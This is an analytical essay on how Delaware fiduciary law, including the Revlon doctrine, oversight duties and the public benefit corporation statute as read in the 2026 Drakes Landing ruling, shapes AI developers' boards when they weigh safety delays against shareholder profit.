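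In *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc.*, Chandler (2011) reluctantly ruled for the board, five months after striking down craigslist's rights plan. He thought Airgas's shareholders already knew everything they needed to decide for themselves, but he considered himself bound by *Time* and other precedents. Those precedents let a board block a bid that it believes, in good faith and on reasonable grounds, is too low, even if most shareholders want to accept. He also confirmed that a premium bid does not by itself trigger the *Revlon* duty. But he did not give boards a permanent veto, and he reviewed the directors' motives and evidence under enhanced scrutiny.

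Airgas's directors had defended their rights plan as a way to get shareholders more money, which craigslist's directors had declined to do. (In 2015 Air Liquide agreed to buy Airgas for $143 a share, though Chandler could not have known that.)

### Did Twitter have to sell to Musk?

These rulings make it hard to accept Gadinis's claim that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's offer.

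Twitter (2022) described the negotiations in the proxy statement it sent shareholders before they voted on the sale. On 13 April 2022 Musk offered to buy the company for $54.20 a share in cash, 38% above the share price just before he disclosed his stake. Two days later the board adopted a rights plan that would dilute the stake of anyone who acquired 15% of the company without the board's approval. Musk announced $46.5 billion of financing on 21 April. Nobody else made an offer. On 25 April Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan advised that the price was fair to shareholders, and the board unanimously agreed to sell.

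Nothing had triggered the *Revlon* duty before Twitter's board decided to sell. *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, 2023) argues that until the directors signed, they could have kept the rights plan and refused Musk because the price was too low or because he threatened the company's culture. Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, likewise wrote that the board was under "no legal compulsion" to accept (*The Twitter Board Bears Personal Responsibility for a Bad Outcome in the Twitter Sale*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). Twitter's shareholders elected only some of the directors each year, and Gordon thought the board's position was secure until the 2024 annual meeting.

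Twitter's directors would have found it harder than Airgas's to defend a refusal, because their advisers called Musk's price fair, whereas Airgas's advisers had called the bid inadequate. Twitter's advisers had also used optimistic forecasts, in which the company's market share rose from a historical average of about 2.1% to 3.3% by 2027. To refuse on price, the directors would have needed good evidence that Twitter could beat those forecasts. They might have argued instead that Musk would drive away users and advertisers, but that would not have hurt the shareholders, who were to be paid entirely in cash.

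Gadinis is therefore wrong if he means that a high enough offer obliges a board to sell. His argument is stronger for the directors he imagined, who believe that Musk is offering more than the company is worth but would refuse because of what he might do to public debate. If they said so in court, they would sound much like craigslist's directors. A judge could order them to withdraw the rights plan, and a finding of bad faith would also expose them to damages.

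Bebchuk and colleagues also think the board could have bargained on behalf of Twitter's employees. Musk laid off about 3,700 people a week after the deal closed. Paying each of them $50,000 would have cost $185 million, or 1.8% of the $10.3 billion premium that the other shareholders received. The company's four top executives gained about $215 million between them. Twitter's leaders apparently did not even ask Musk for an informal promise about layoffs.

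This part of the argument is weaker. Courts apply *Revlon* to the terms on which a board agrees to a cash sale, and Revlon's own directors lost partly because they had bargained for noteholders. *The Horror The Horror Scholars Accuse Twitter Directors of Putting Stockholders First*, a blog post about the study, replies that Delaware directors may consider other groups only so far as this helps shareholders. Twitter's board could still have defended a modest severance promise as a way to keep staff working until the sale closed. A PBC's board would have had more freedom, because the Court of Chancery ruled in July 2026 that PBC directors do not have the traditional *Revlon* duty (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*).

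### When the law requires caution

Corporate law can also push a conventional board toward safety. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders accused the company's leaders of knowingly putting profit ahead of compliance with mine safety law. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), Leo Strine, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Directors are disloyal to a company if they knowingly make it break the law, however profitable that might be. Strine thought the shareholders' claims were serious, but he refused to block Massey's sale to another mining company.

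The *Massey* rule is of little use where no safety law applies, but California passed one in 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A board that knowingly let its company violate such a law to launch sooner could not defend itself by pointing to the extra revenue.

Directors also have a duty to stay informed about what the company is doing. *In re Caremark* (1996) concerned a health care company that had agreed to pay about $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors. The Court of Chancery said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them about legal compliance. The Delaware Supreme Court later treated this duty as part of the duty of loyalty, so an exculpation clause does not cover it. But a shareholder who sues has to show that the board made no real effort or consciously ignored warnings,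 not just that the system worked badly.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is one of the few cases in which shareholders got past that hurdle. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, and the company recalled all its products. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and that managers' reports of contamination never reached the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream and that the directors therefore had to try to monitor it themselves. The case later settled for $60 million.

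An AI developer that sells little besides its models looks rather like Blue Bell. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen propose a mandatory board committee on security and safety at AI start-ups. Such a committee would fill the gap that Blue Bell's shareholders complained about. It would also make the directors harder to sue, because they could point to it as evidence of effort.

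It is less clear that a court would extend *Marchand* to the dangers of AI models in general. Food companies have to follow detailed safety regulations, and oversight claims have been most successful where a board ignored legal duties. In 2009, Chandler dismissed a claim by Citigroup's shareholders that its directors had missed warning signs in the mortgage market, because the claim concerned business risk. The duty of oversight, like the duties Laster described in the Meta case, also protects the company rather than the public. Money recovered in a suit like *Marchand* normally goes to the company, not to the people it hurt.

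### A three-month delay

Suppose a conventional AI developer has a new model ready to sell. Its safety staff want three more months to test whether the model would help people carry out cyberattacks, and the finance chief says the delay will cost $300 million in revenue. For simplicity, assume all of that would have been profit.

Board A reads the safety report, asks questions and approves the delay. It records in the minutes that a serious incident could bring lawsuits, a government crackdown and the loss of business customers. It also records rough estimates that an incident would cost the company $10 billion and that the chance of one is 4% if the model launches now and 1% if it launches after testing. On these estimates, the tests would save an expected (0.04 − 0.01) × $10 billion = $300 million, which equals the cost of the delay.

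A shareholder who sues might persuade everyone that the tests reduced the risk by only one percentage point. In that case, the tests saved an expected $100 million, and the delay left the company $200 million worse off on average. The directors should still win, because they informed themselves, had no personal stake and gave a rational business reason. The directors probably did not even need the estimate, since the judges in *Shlensky* did not ask Wrigley for one.

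Board B reads the same report and approves the same delay. Its directors state in the minutes that they expect shareholders to lose money permanently, and that shareholders' returns do not matter when public safety is at stake.

Both delays cost the company the same amount, but only Board B disclaimed any intention of benefiting shareholders. Its delay therefore resembles *eBay*, where Chandler objected that craigslist's rights plan was not meant to benefit shareholders. A shareholder could quote Board B's minutes as evidence of bad faith. If the judge agreed, the board would lose the business judgment rule's protection, and the exculpation clause would not cover the damages.

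Even so, Board B might win. Its lawyers would cite *Shlensky*, where the judges found commercial reasons for a man who had allegedly said he did not care about them. They would also point out that craigslist's directors had to justify a takeover defense under enhanced scrutiny, whereas a shareholder attacking a product delay has to prove bad faith. The three-month delay would probably be over before any trial, so the shareholder could only seek damages and would have to prove what an earlier launch would have earned. But *Shlensky* is an Illinois decision, and the Disney and craigslist rulings are more recent and come from Delaware. Board B has taken a legal risk that it could easily have avoided, assuming its directors also cared about lawsuits and customers.

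This largely rewards boards for choosing their words carefully, which is why Stout and Elhauge doubted that the duty to shareholders restrains directors much. But a board cannot safely write down whatever its lawyers suggest. Shareholders can often inspect board papers before they sue, and if the case goes ahead, their lawyers can read emails and question directors under oath. Chancellor Chandler did not believe the reason that craigslist's directors gave for their rights plan. If Board A's emails showed that it had invented its commercial reasons, it would look dishonest as well as indifferent to shareholders.

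Board A's reasons also limit what it can do next. If the tests find nothing wrong and customers are asking for the model, Board A will struggle to justify waiting another year, while Board B's reasoning could support a delay of any length. A conventional board therefore has the most freedom when safety might plausibly be profitable. Directors who are convinced that it never will be, but want to hold the model back anyway, cannot honestly give Board A's reasons.

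## What does Delaware's statute change for a public benefit corporation?

Board B could have avoided most of its legal risk if its company had been a PBC. The directors of a PBC may record that a delay will cost shareholders $300 million, that they don't expect to earn it back, and that they are going ahead because the model could hurt people. They should still leave out the line saying shareholders' returns don't matter. The reasons are in sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's corporation law, which the legislature added in 2013 and revised in 2020. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* gives the current text.

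Section 361 keeps the rest of the corporation law in force for a PBC unless the PBC sections provide otherwise. Shareholders still elect the directors, the board still runs the business, and the charter can still contain an exculpation clause. Under section 368, the PBC rules don't change the law for conventional corporations, apart from one rule on mergers with nonprofits. The Grunin Center feared that judges would treat a conventional board more strictly just because it could have chosen the PBC form. Read literally, section 368 should prevent that.

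### Naming a benefit

Section 362 defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation "intended to produce a public benefit" and to operate responsibly and sustainably. Its charter must identify it as a PBC and name at least one specific benefit. The statute defines a benefit broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction of a negative one, on any group of people, entities, communities or interests other than the shareholders in their role as shareholders. Reducing the misuse of AI models and improving school lunches would both count.

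Many companies have used this freedom to promise very little. In *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2020) read the charters of 13 Delaware PBCs, including the three that had listed their shares by then. The insurer Lemonade had promised to become "the world's most loved insurance company," and they questioned whose love the company meant. The egg producer Vital Farms wanted, among other things, to bring joy to its customers. They thought only MPower's purpose, lending to students from low-income backgrounds, could be measured objectively.

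Some of this vagueness is ordinary legal caution. The practitioner guide *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020) advises a company that feeds schoolchildren to name nutritious meals as its benefit and leave out how it supplies them, so that it can change its methods without amending its charter. But a shareholder who accuses directors of neglecting the benefit has to show what they neglected, which is difficult when the charter names a benefit as vague as joy.

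A PBC must also identify itself as one on its stock certificates and in its notices of shareholder meetings. If its name doesn't do so, it generally has to inform anyone to whom it issues shares before it is listed on an exchange. Chandler faulted craigslist's owners for choosing an ordinary for-profit form and then taking eBay's money. An investor in a PBC, by contrast, has been warned that profit isn't the only aim.

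### What "balances" requires

Under section 365(a), the board must manage the company in a way that "balances" these interests:

- the shareholders' pecuniary, meaning financial, interests;
- the best interests of people materially affected by what the company does;
- the public benefit named in the charter.

The statute does not define "balance" or use the word "maximize." It doesn't rank or weight the interests, and it sets no minimum return for shareholders and no minimum spending on the mission. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo point out that the company's named benefit has no priority over the more general obligation to everyone the company affects. An AI developer's directors might therefore have to weigh the interests of its users against those of its employees or people living near its data centers, as well as those of shareholders. The balancing requirement applies even when the board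 is selling control of the company, as the Court of Chancery confirmed in the July 2026 ruling that Wachtell Lipton (2026) summarized.

David Yosifon, a law professor at Santa Clara University, warns against reading "balances" as an order to treat the interests equally. He cites the Oxford English Dictionary, where the verb mostly refers to weighing considerations against each other to see which matters more. Directors, he writes, "are instructed to do ethics." The interests can conflict, since higher wages can mean higher prices for customers, and stricter environmental protection can mean both higher prices and lower wages. The board decides how much each interest counts and can decide differently next year. Directors of a conventional corporation choose how to serve shareholders, while PBC directors also have a good deal of choice about which ends to serve.

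The legislature could have set a more exact requirement. *Unbecoming Public Benefit Corporations* (McDonnell 2026) describes several ways companies could set one themselves, proposed by Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA. A company could set a minimum for earnings and separate minimums for social goals, such as the wage premium it pays and the time off it gives employees to volunteer. Falling short on earnings would be a reason to cut back on the social goals, and vice versa. The company could also fix a ratio, as a developer does by reserving a percentage of apartments for low-income tenants, or maximize profit subject to producing a set amount of social good.

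McDonnell finds these ideas useful but worries that companies would concentrate on whatever they measured and neglect the rest. For instance, an AI developer that promised to spend a fixed share of its computing power on safety research would have a reason to label as much of its work as possible "safety." This problem makes the legislature's silence easier to understand. But without any numbers, outsiders can rarely tell whether a board has balanced interests badly or just weighed them differently than they would have.

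### What directors owe to the people they are supposed to help

Under Section 365(b), a PBC's directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. If an AI company named public safety as its benefit and then ignored it, someone harmed by its model might have an ordinary injury claim against the company, but could not sue the directors for failing to balance safety with shareholders' financial interests. Directors still owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can enforce the balancing requirement in court.

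Under the safe harbor in Section 365(b), a director who makes a decision involving balancing satisfies their fiduciary duties if the decision was informed and disinterested and was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." An informed, disinterested decision is therefore protected if even one sensible person might have agreed with it, and a shareholder can't win by showing that most would have decided differently. The wording closely resembles the test for waste.

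Section 365(c) deals with conflicts of interest and with bad faith, which was the main danger for Board B. Directors often own stock, and a director with $50 million in stock has an obvious reason to give shareholders' returns a lot of weight. Under this section, owning stock does not by itself make a director conflicted, unless it would in a conventional corporation. If directors have no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of an exculpation clause, unless the charter provides otherwise.

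Yosifon thinks this protection might even cover failures of oversight like the one Blue Bell's shareholders alleged, at least where the oversight relates to balancing. That may read the statute too broadly, because Section 365(c) covers only a failure to balance, and a board that never set up any system for learning about serious dangers has arguably failed at something more basic. It would be even harder to describe knowingly breaking a safety law as a balancing decision.

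### Could shareholders' returns count for almost nothing?

A board that gave shareholders' returns no weight would breach section 365(a), because directors can't balance an interest they have decided to ignore. Board B's minutes would therefore be a mistake even at a PBC. Its directors would do better to write that they had considered the $300 million and thought the danger to the public outweighed it.

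It is harder to judge whether directors may give those returns *almost* no weight. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo suggest that shareholders could complain if directors stopped pursuing one of the three interests, or pursued it so weakly that they were consciously disregarding it. Shareholders could also challenge a trade-off that no rational person would make. So there seems to be a minimum, but a low one. The two lawyers also say that the shareholders' part of the balance could be thought of as a "competitive return." That would be a much more demanding standard, and nothing in the statute's wording supports it.

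Dorff (2026), in *A Strong First Step*, writes that the statute permits boards to put other interests ahead of profit, and that courts will probably be as reluctant to interfere as they are with conventional boards. Yosifon goes further and expects that a PBC's board will not have to be reasonable. Both describe a board's freedom to decide how much weight each interest gets, which is a little different from freedom to give one of them no weight at all.

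How far directors can put other interests ahead of profit probably depends on whether they are making a single decision or following a standing policy. If they believed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, they could let public safety outweigh almost any revenue, because many people of sound judgment would do the same. Directors who turned down profitable, harmless business year after year and never discussed shareholders' financial interests would have more trouble claiming that they were still balancing those interests against others.

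The same freedom lets a board favor profit nearly every time, so long as it really considers the other interests. It can also let a board pursue its mission recklessly. Yosifon imagines a PBC that develops AI partly to protect the environment. Its directors decide that AI will help the environment so much that they should build it quickly, even if generating the electricity to train it devastates the surrounding area. He thinks the statute would protect them, and he warns against assuming that PBCs will be gentler than other companies.

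### Was it "legally in place" that the public would win?

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, described the form in much stronger terms on a podcast in March 2022. According to the transcript in Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), she said PBC status had helped Anthropic set expectations with investors and employees. She said that if profit and benefit to the world ever conflicted, "it was legally in place that the latter one would win," but added that she was not a lawyer.

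Section 365 lets the board decide what to do when profit and the public benefit conflict, and doesn't require it to put either first. It protects directors who choose the public benefit, but it equally protects directors who make an informed and disinterested choice in favor of profit. The people who would lose from that choice can't sue.

Amodei's example was more accurate than her summary. She imagined that Anthropic had built a language model it considered unsafe and wanted to study further, while a shareholder wanted the revenue from selling it. A PBC's board could certainly hold the model back and openly say why. She was wrong that shareholders could not sue, although the safe harbor would make it hard for them to win. She also overstated the contrast with a conventional corporation, because Board A could hold back the same model if it honestly expected a commercial benefit from doing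 so.

She was more careful in February 2024, when she told students in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* that Anthropic was "somewhat legally protected" from shareholder lawsuits if it delayed a model over safety, but that the protection was "not perfect." This fairly describes section 365(b). Her brother Dario, the company's chief executive, had said on the 2022 podcast that such a structure may be more important as a way to explain a company's intentions, so that investors and employees aren't surprised later. Most scholars who study PBCs would probably accept his view more readily than the idea of a legal guarantee.

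### The 2020 amendments

At first, a conventional corporation could become a PBC only with the approval of 90% of its shares, which was nearly impossible for a listed company to get. The legislature lowered the threshold to two-thirds in 2015. A further act, signed in July 2020, removed the special thresholds for converting in either direction. A corporation can now become a PBC, or stop being one, by amending its charter with the approval of its board and the holders of a simple majority of its outstanding shares. Two months after the signing, Veeva announced that it was considering conversion.

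The same act gave directors more protection. Previously, a director's failure to balance interests as the statute requires was shielded from counting as bad faith only if the PBC's charter said so. Since 2020, directors have had that protection unless the charter removes it. The rule that owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest also dates from 2020.

When OpenAI was planning its restructuring in 2024, several critics said that these changes had made the form easier to adopt for show. In Pioneers Post's *Is OpenAI impact washing by becoming a public benefit corporation?*, Melanie Rieback, who co-founded a nonprofit incubator for start-ups, argued that the changes shielded chief executives from investors who wanted to hold them to their social promises. Andrew Kassoy co-founded B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies' social performance and wrote the model for many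 states' benefit corporation laws. He objected that a Delaware PBC has to report on its impact only every two years and chooses its own measurements. Luke Fletcher, a lawyer at Bates Wells, disagreed with Rieback and thought the legislature was only reassuring directors that a PBC carries no more legal risk than other companies.

Some of these complaints are about rules that date from 2013, not 2020. The reporting rule has not changed since then. Pioneers Post lists the ownership threshold for lawsuits among the 2020 changes, but the original act already had one, though the legislature revised that section in 2020. The lower threshold for becoming a public benefit corporation matters little to start-ups, because founders can choose the form when they incorporate, as Anthropic's did. Making it easier to leave the form probably weakened it most, because a company's promise to balance shareholders'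 interests with those of others is worth less to employees and customers if a bare majority of shares can cancel it.

A company can fix this by setting a higher threshold in its charter, but few have. In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) examined all 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies set up only to merge with another business. Only four of their charters required more than a simple majority to abandon PBC status or change the named benefit. Of the other 15, 13 required a larger majority to change other parts of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to write such a clause. Dammann suspects they left it out because they were inexperienced with PBCs. Most of the law firms involved had taken only one PBC public, and companies with more experienced firms tended to have stronger commitments. He therefore advises lawmakers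 to wait before tightening the rules.

### How PBCs behave

Thousands of private companies have chosen the PBC form, but few of them are large. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon counted three listed PBCs in October 2020. In 2026, after the July ruling, Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counted nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that had listed or were about to. Most of the evidence on listed PBCs therefore comes from a handful of companies, all far smaller than Anthropic.

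Section 366 requires a report at least every two years, which is the obvious place to look for evidence of balancing. The report must include the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, the standards the board uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success in meeting the objectives. Since the board chooses the objectives and the standards, it is assessing its own work. Unless the company's charter or bylaws require more, no outsider has to check the report, and the company has to give it only to shareholders.

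Fisch and Davidoff Solomon cite one study that found 8–10% of benefit corporations complying with their state's reporting rules, and another that found only one of 697 in Nevada had posted the required report on its website. Later studies mostly found compliance below 20%. These figures don't apply directly to Delaware, where a company can obey the law without publishing anything. Securities law requires listed PBCs to disclose far more to the public, but Dorff read several of their filings and found that none explained in any useful detail how the board meant to balance profit against purpose.

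Comparisons with conventional companies have found small differences or none. Dammann matched each of the 19 PBCs with 20 conventional corporations of similar size that had been public for the same length of time. The PBCs did not score significantly better on the environmental, social and governance ratings that many investors use. With so few PBCs, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In addition, 16 of the PBCs had obtained B Lab's certification for themselves or a subsidiary. Dorff describes work by Patrick Corrigan showing that listed PBCs disclosed somewhat more about their workforce than comparable companies did, such as who is in it and how the board oversees it.

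PBCs also don't give away much money. Lemonade, which advertises its charitable giving, donated $631,000 in 2019, about 1% of its revenue, though it had never made a profit.

Investors do not seem to mind the form. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) found that venture capital funds were coming to regard PBCs as investments that could earn an acceptable return, and that most of the money came from investors who wanted only profit. Dorff finds this encouraging because PBCs need capital to have any effect on the economy. But McDonnell thinks the form should be for founders and investors who will give up some profit for a cause, and he would be glad if it scared off everyone else.

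Fisch and Davidoff Solomon say investors are calm because shareholders in a PBC keep every power they have in a conventional corporation. Only shareholders can elect directors, approve a merger or drop PBC status, and the share price will fall if the board disappoints them. Etsy gave legal uncertainty as a reason for not becoming a PBC, but Fisch and Davidoff Solomon say it abandoned the plan under pressure from activist investors after missing its earnings targets. Converting first would not have removed that pressure.

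Dorff accepts most of this but still thinks the form is worthwhile. He says the statute is poor at enforcing a social purpose but excellent at reinforcing one that a company already has. He argues that the profit rule for conventional corporations matters, even though courts rarely enforce it, because lawyers keep reciting it to directors, who then design executives' pay around it. A PBC's directors hear different advice. McDonnell replies that sincere founders need to be able to say "if I'm lying, you can sue me," but the statute does not let them say it convincingly. He wants stronger enforcement now, while Dorff would wait until more companies have tried the form because he fears that lawsuits would discourage them from adopting it.

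The evidence so far can't settle that argument. Dorff's claim is about companies that were sincere to begin with, and such companies would probably behave better than average under any statute. Testing the claim would require comparing them with equally sincere companies that stayed conventional, and matching companies on size and years since listing doesn't ensure that they are equally sincere.

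## How would a court judge a public benefit corporation's board, and who could sue?

Delaware's PBC statute was 13 years old before a judge explained in writing what it means for directors' duties. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery did so on 29 July 2026, when he dismissed a lawsuit over a student lender's emergency financing in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026). The same rules apply to the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI.

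### MPower runs short of cash

The lender was MPower Financing, the PBC whose purpose Fisch and Davidoff Solomon had thought measurable. It lends to international students and had issued more than $600 million in loans. In late 2024 it seemed headed for a profit. But its agreements with its own lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it had failed to find buyers for new shares at more than $20 each.

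Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5% of its stock, and Tilden Park had chosen two of MPower's directors. On 20 January the funds offered MPower $15 million. On 30 January, a day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and asked for the right to swap their existing debt for new shares at $2.04 each, a price that later rose to $2.25. Investors in MPower's last funding round, in 2021, had paid $15.50 a share.

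The swap would raise the two funds' stake to nearly 85% and cut everyone else's from 74.5% to 15%. Another shareholder with 10% of the company would end up with about 2% (10% × 15 ÷ 74.5).

The board approved the terms on 31 January but kept the right to look for a better deal. Tilden Park's two directors did not vote. In February the board handed the decision to a special committee of three directors with no stake in the financing. One of them, Phillip Riese, had said that shareholders should get to approve any financing that diluted them. The company's outside lawyer also recommended a shareholder vote, and the chief executive agreed. One of Tilden Park's directors objected and suggested that the committee hire its own lawyers.

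It did so, and hired a financial adviser, Gordian Capital, to find the same amount of money with much less dilution. Other investors had from 6 to 15 March to study the company's records and make an offer. The shareholders who later sued said Gordian never approached obvious candidates such as Sallie Mae and SoFi. Gordian also turned away a group of existing shareholders who offered $20 million, though the complaint did not include the offer's terms.

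In mid-March, shareholders who together owned more than half the stock wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote, but they never got one. The committee approved the deal on 28 March. By then, the new loan had grown to about $28 million. A separate agreement let the two funds appoint seven directors between them and gave each fund a veto over new shares, new debt, mergers, and the hiring and firing of managers.

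Investors with nearly 30% of the common stock sued in August 2025. They accused the three committee members of breaching their fiduciary duties and the two funds of helping them do it.

### Why the shareholders lost

At a conventional corporation, a deal that handed over control like this would have triggered the *Revlon* duty to seek the best price. Cook had to decide whether that duty binds a PBC's directors, and found that Delaware's judges have never been clear about what kind of rule *Revlon* is. They have sometimes treated it as a standard of conduct, which obliges directors to get the best price, and sometimes as a standard of review, under which judges examine more closely than usual whether directors behaved reasonably.

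Cook concluded that *Revlon* cannot apply to a PBC as a standard of conduct. Directors who must balance three interests under section 365(a) cannot make price their only objective. Even the plaintiffs accepted that a court would have to modify *Revlon* for a PBC.

It might survive as a standard of review. Judges watch sales of control closely because directors can have private reasons for preferring one buyer, and a public benefit in the charter doesn't remove those reasons. Cook suggested that a court might ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He called this "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, but did not decide whether it applies. He also cited a 2014 article by Frederick Alexander and colleagues that suggested a different compromise, in which judges could check that the board had made a reasonable effort to get the most total value out of a sale, and then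 defer to it on how to divide that value between shareholders and everyone else.

Cook could leave this question undecided because the safe harbor in section 365(b) resolved the case. He required the plaintiffs to allege facts suggesting that the committee's decision was uninformed or conflicted, or that no one of sound judgment would approve it.

The plaintiffs conceded that all three committee members were disinterested. Cook read the condition about sound judgment as the test for waste, and a deal is waste only if the company received essentially nothing for what it gave. MPower had received money it urgently needed, and the plaintiffs did not argue otherwise.

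That left the question of whether the committee was informed, a word the statute does not define. Under the business judgment rule, directors fail to inform themselves only if they are grossly negligent, which in Delaware means close to reckless. Under enhanced scrutiny, they fail if their efforts were unreasonable. Cook thought the plaintiffs' claim failed under both tests, so he didn't choose between them. The plaintiffs had admitted they had no facts showing gross negligence. Their complaint was entirely about the search for a better offer, which concerns only the shareholders' financial interests. They had not alleged that the committee neglected to learn how the deal would affect students or anyone else.

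The plaintiffs had a better argument, that the committee had done no balancing at all. But they first raised it in a later brief, when it was too late to add to the complaint. Their only support was that they had seen no record of balancing, and they had never asked to see the records. Cook dismissed the case with prejudice, so they cannot bring the same claims again.

The committee therefore won without anyone showing that it had considered the students. Its members may well have reasoned that a bankrupt lender is no use to students, but they did not have to prove it. *Drakes Landing* is an odd first test of the statute because the directors had not given up money for a mission. Their shareholders accused them of striking a bad bargain, and the statute protected them even though it was written for mission-driven companies.

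### How much the ruling settles

Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) warns lawyers against reading the decision too broadly. Cook ruled on the complaint alone, before either side had produced evidence, and after the plaintiffs had conceded a good deal. He is a trial judge, so the Delaware Supreme Court could overrule him. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of an appeal or a later ruling on the same sections.

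Law firms treat the conclusion about *Revlon* as the main holding, and Cook presented it as a holding. It is probably right, since it follows closely from the wording of section 365(a). But a later judge who disagreed could point out that the safe harbor would have resolved the case whatever *Revlon* required.

The meaning of "informed" is less settled. Cook wrote that a plaintiff must allege that directors failed to inform themselves "as to the three interests" they have to balance. Gibson Dunn takes this to mean a failure on all three. On that reading, a board that studied its revenue forecasts carefully but never asked about safety would count as informed, which would defeat the purpose of the balancing requirement. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, describe the plaintiffs' failure more loosely,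 as not challenging the whole of the committee's balancing. A judge hearing a stronger complaint could hold that complete ignorance of one interest is enough.

Other passages were not needed to decide the case, so they do not bind anyone. Cook wrote that even without section 365(b), he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the case on two other grounds: the exculpation clause in MPower's charter and section 144 of the corporation statute, which the legislature rewrote in 2025.

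Section 144 deals mainly with transactions in which a director, an officer or a controlling shareholder has a personal interest. Greco and Guarnera explain that such a transaction is now generally safe from challenge if disinterested directors approve it in good faith and without gross negligence, or if disinterested shareholders vote for it. A controlling shareholder who wants to take the company private generally needs both approvals. With the required approval, the section rules out court orders as well as damages. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the provisions on controlling shareholders on 27 February 2026, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*.

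An AI company would rely on section 144 if, for example, it bought computing power from a large shareholder whose executive sat on its board. The section has little to do with ordinary decisions such as when to release a model. It covers conventional corporations as well as PBCs. Greco and Guarnera think Cook's remarks show that it can protect even a sale of control that would otherwise face scrutiny under *Revlon*. If they are right, the two kinds of company now differ less in practice. A conventional board would still have a duty to seek the best price, but shareholders would find that duty harder to enforce.

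Section 365(b) has an advantage over section 144 and exculpation clauses because it can also protect outsiders, such as companies that invest in or lend to a PBC. The other two limit what a plaintiff can recover but do not change whether the directors breached their duties, so a plaintiff may still be able to sue an outsider for assisting the breach. A director who qualifies under section 365(b) has satisfied those duties, so there is no breach for an outsider to have assisted. The claim against Tilden Park and King Street failed for this reason.

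Shareholders could still be liable for their own misconduct. A controlling shareholder owes duties to the other shareholders, and Gibson Dunn notes that Cook never considered whether the two funds, acting together, were a controlling shareholder. Plaintiffs might have got further if they had first read the committee's minutes and then built their case around the funds' control.

### What it costs to get into court

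MPower's investors owned nearly 30% of the company, well above the minimum that section 367 sets for suits to enforce the balancing requirement. Under the Delaware Code, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need only 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The $2 million minimum therefore applies to listed companies worth more than $100 million.

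Before Anthropic listed, almost nobody could have met the 2% requirement. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, which would make a 2% stake worth $19.3 billion. The true figure was probably somewhat lower, because private valuations usually include shares that don't exist yet, such as those covered by stock options, and section 367 counts only outstanding shares. Even a typical co-founder might have fallen short. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the seven co-founders' combined stake at about 10%, an average of 1.4% each.

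The listing on 19 November 2026 lowered the holding a plaintiff needed to $2 million of stock. That was 24,097 shares at the offer price of $83, or 20,583 at the first day's closing price of $97.17, reported in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. At the closing price, the company's outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion, so a plaintiff needed roughly 0.00015% of them. Without the special rule for listed companies, a plaintiff would have needed about $26 billion of stock.

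OpenAI has not listed, so the 2% rule still applies to it. *Anthropic has officially filed to go public* (Field, 2026) put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion in June 2026, and 2% of that is about $17 billion. The Paypers reports that OpenAI has since been seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new investment, which would raise the 2% to $25 billion. If OpenAI lists in 2027, as its president has suggested it could, the requirement will drop to $2 million for OpenAI too.

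Two million dollars is a lot for an individual but very little for a pension fund, a university or a hedge fund. Shareholders can also pool their holdings, so a thousand people with $2,000 of Anthropic stock each would qualify. But Section 367 keeps the usual conditions for derivative suits, including the rule that plaintiffs must already have owned shares when the board took the action they are suing over. Campaigners who bought shares after a reckless launch could not bring a derivative suit over it.

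The threshold for suing is the same whether shareholders think the board has neglected profit or the mission. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, the benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity." A hedge fund with $2 million of stock can try to enforce that clause, but members of the public have no right to sue under the statute.

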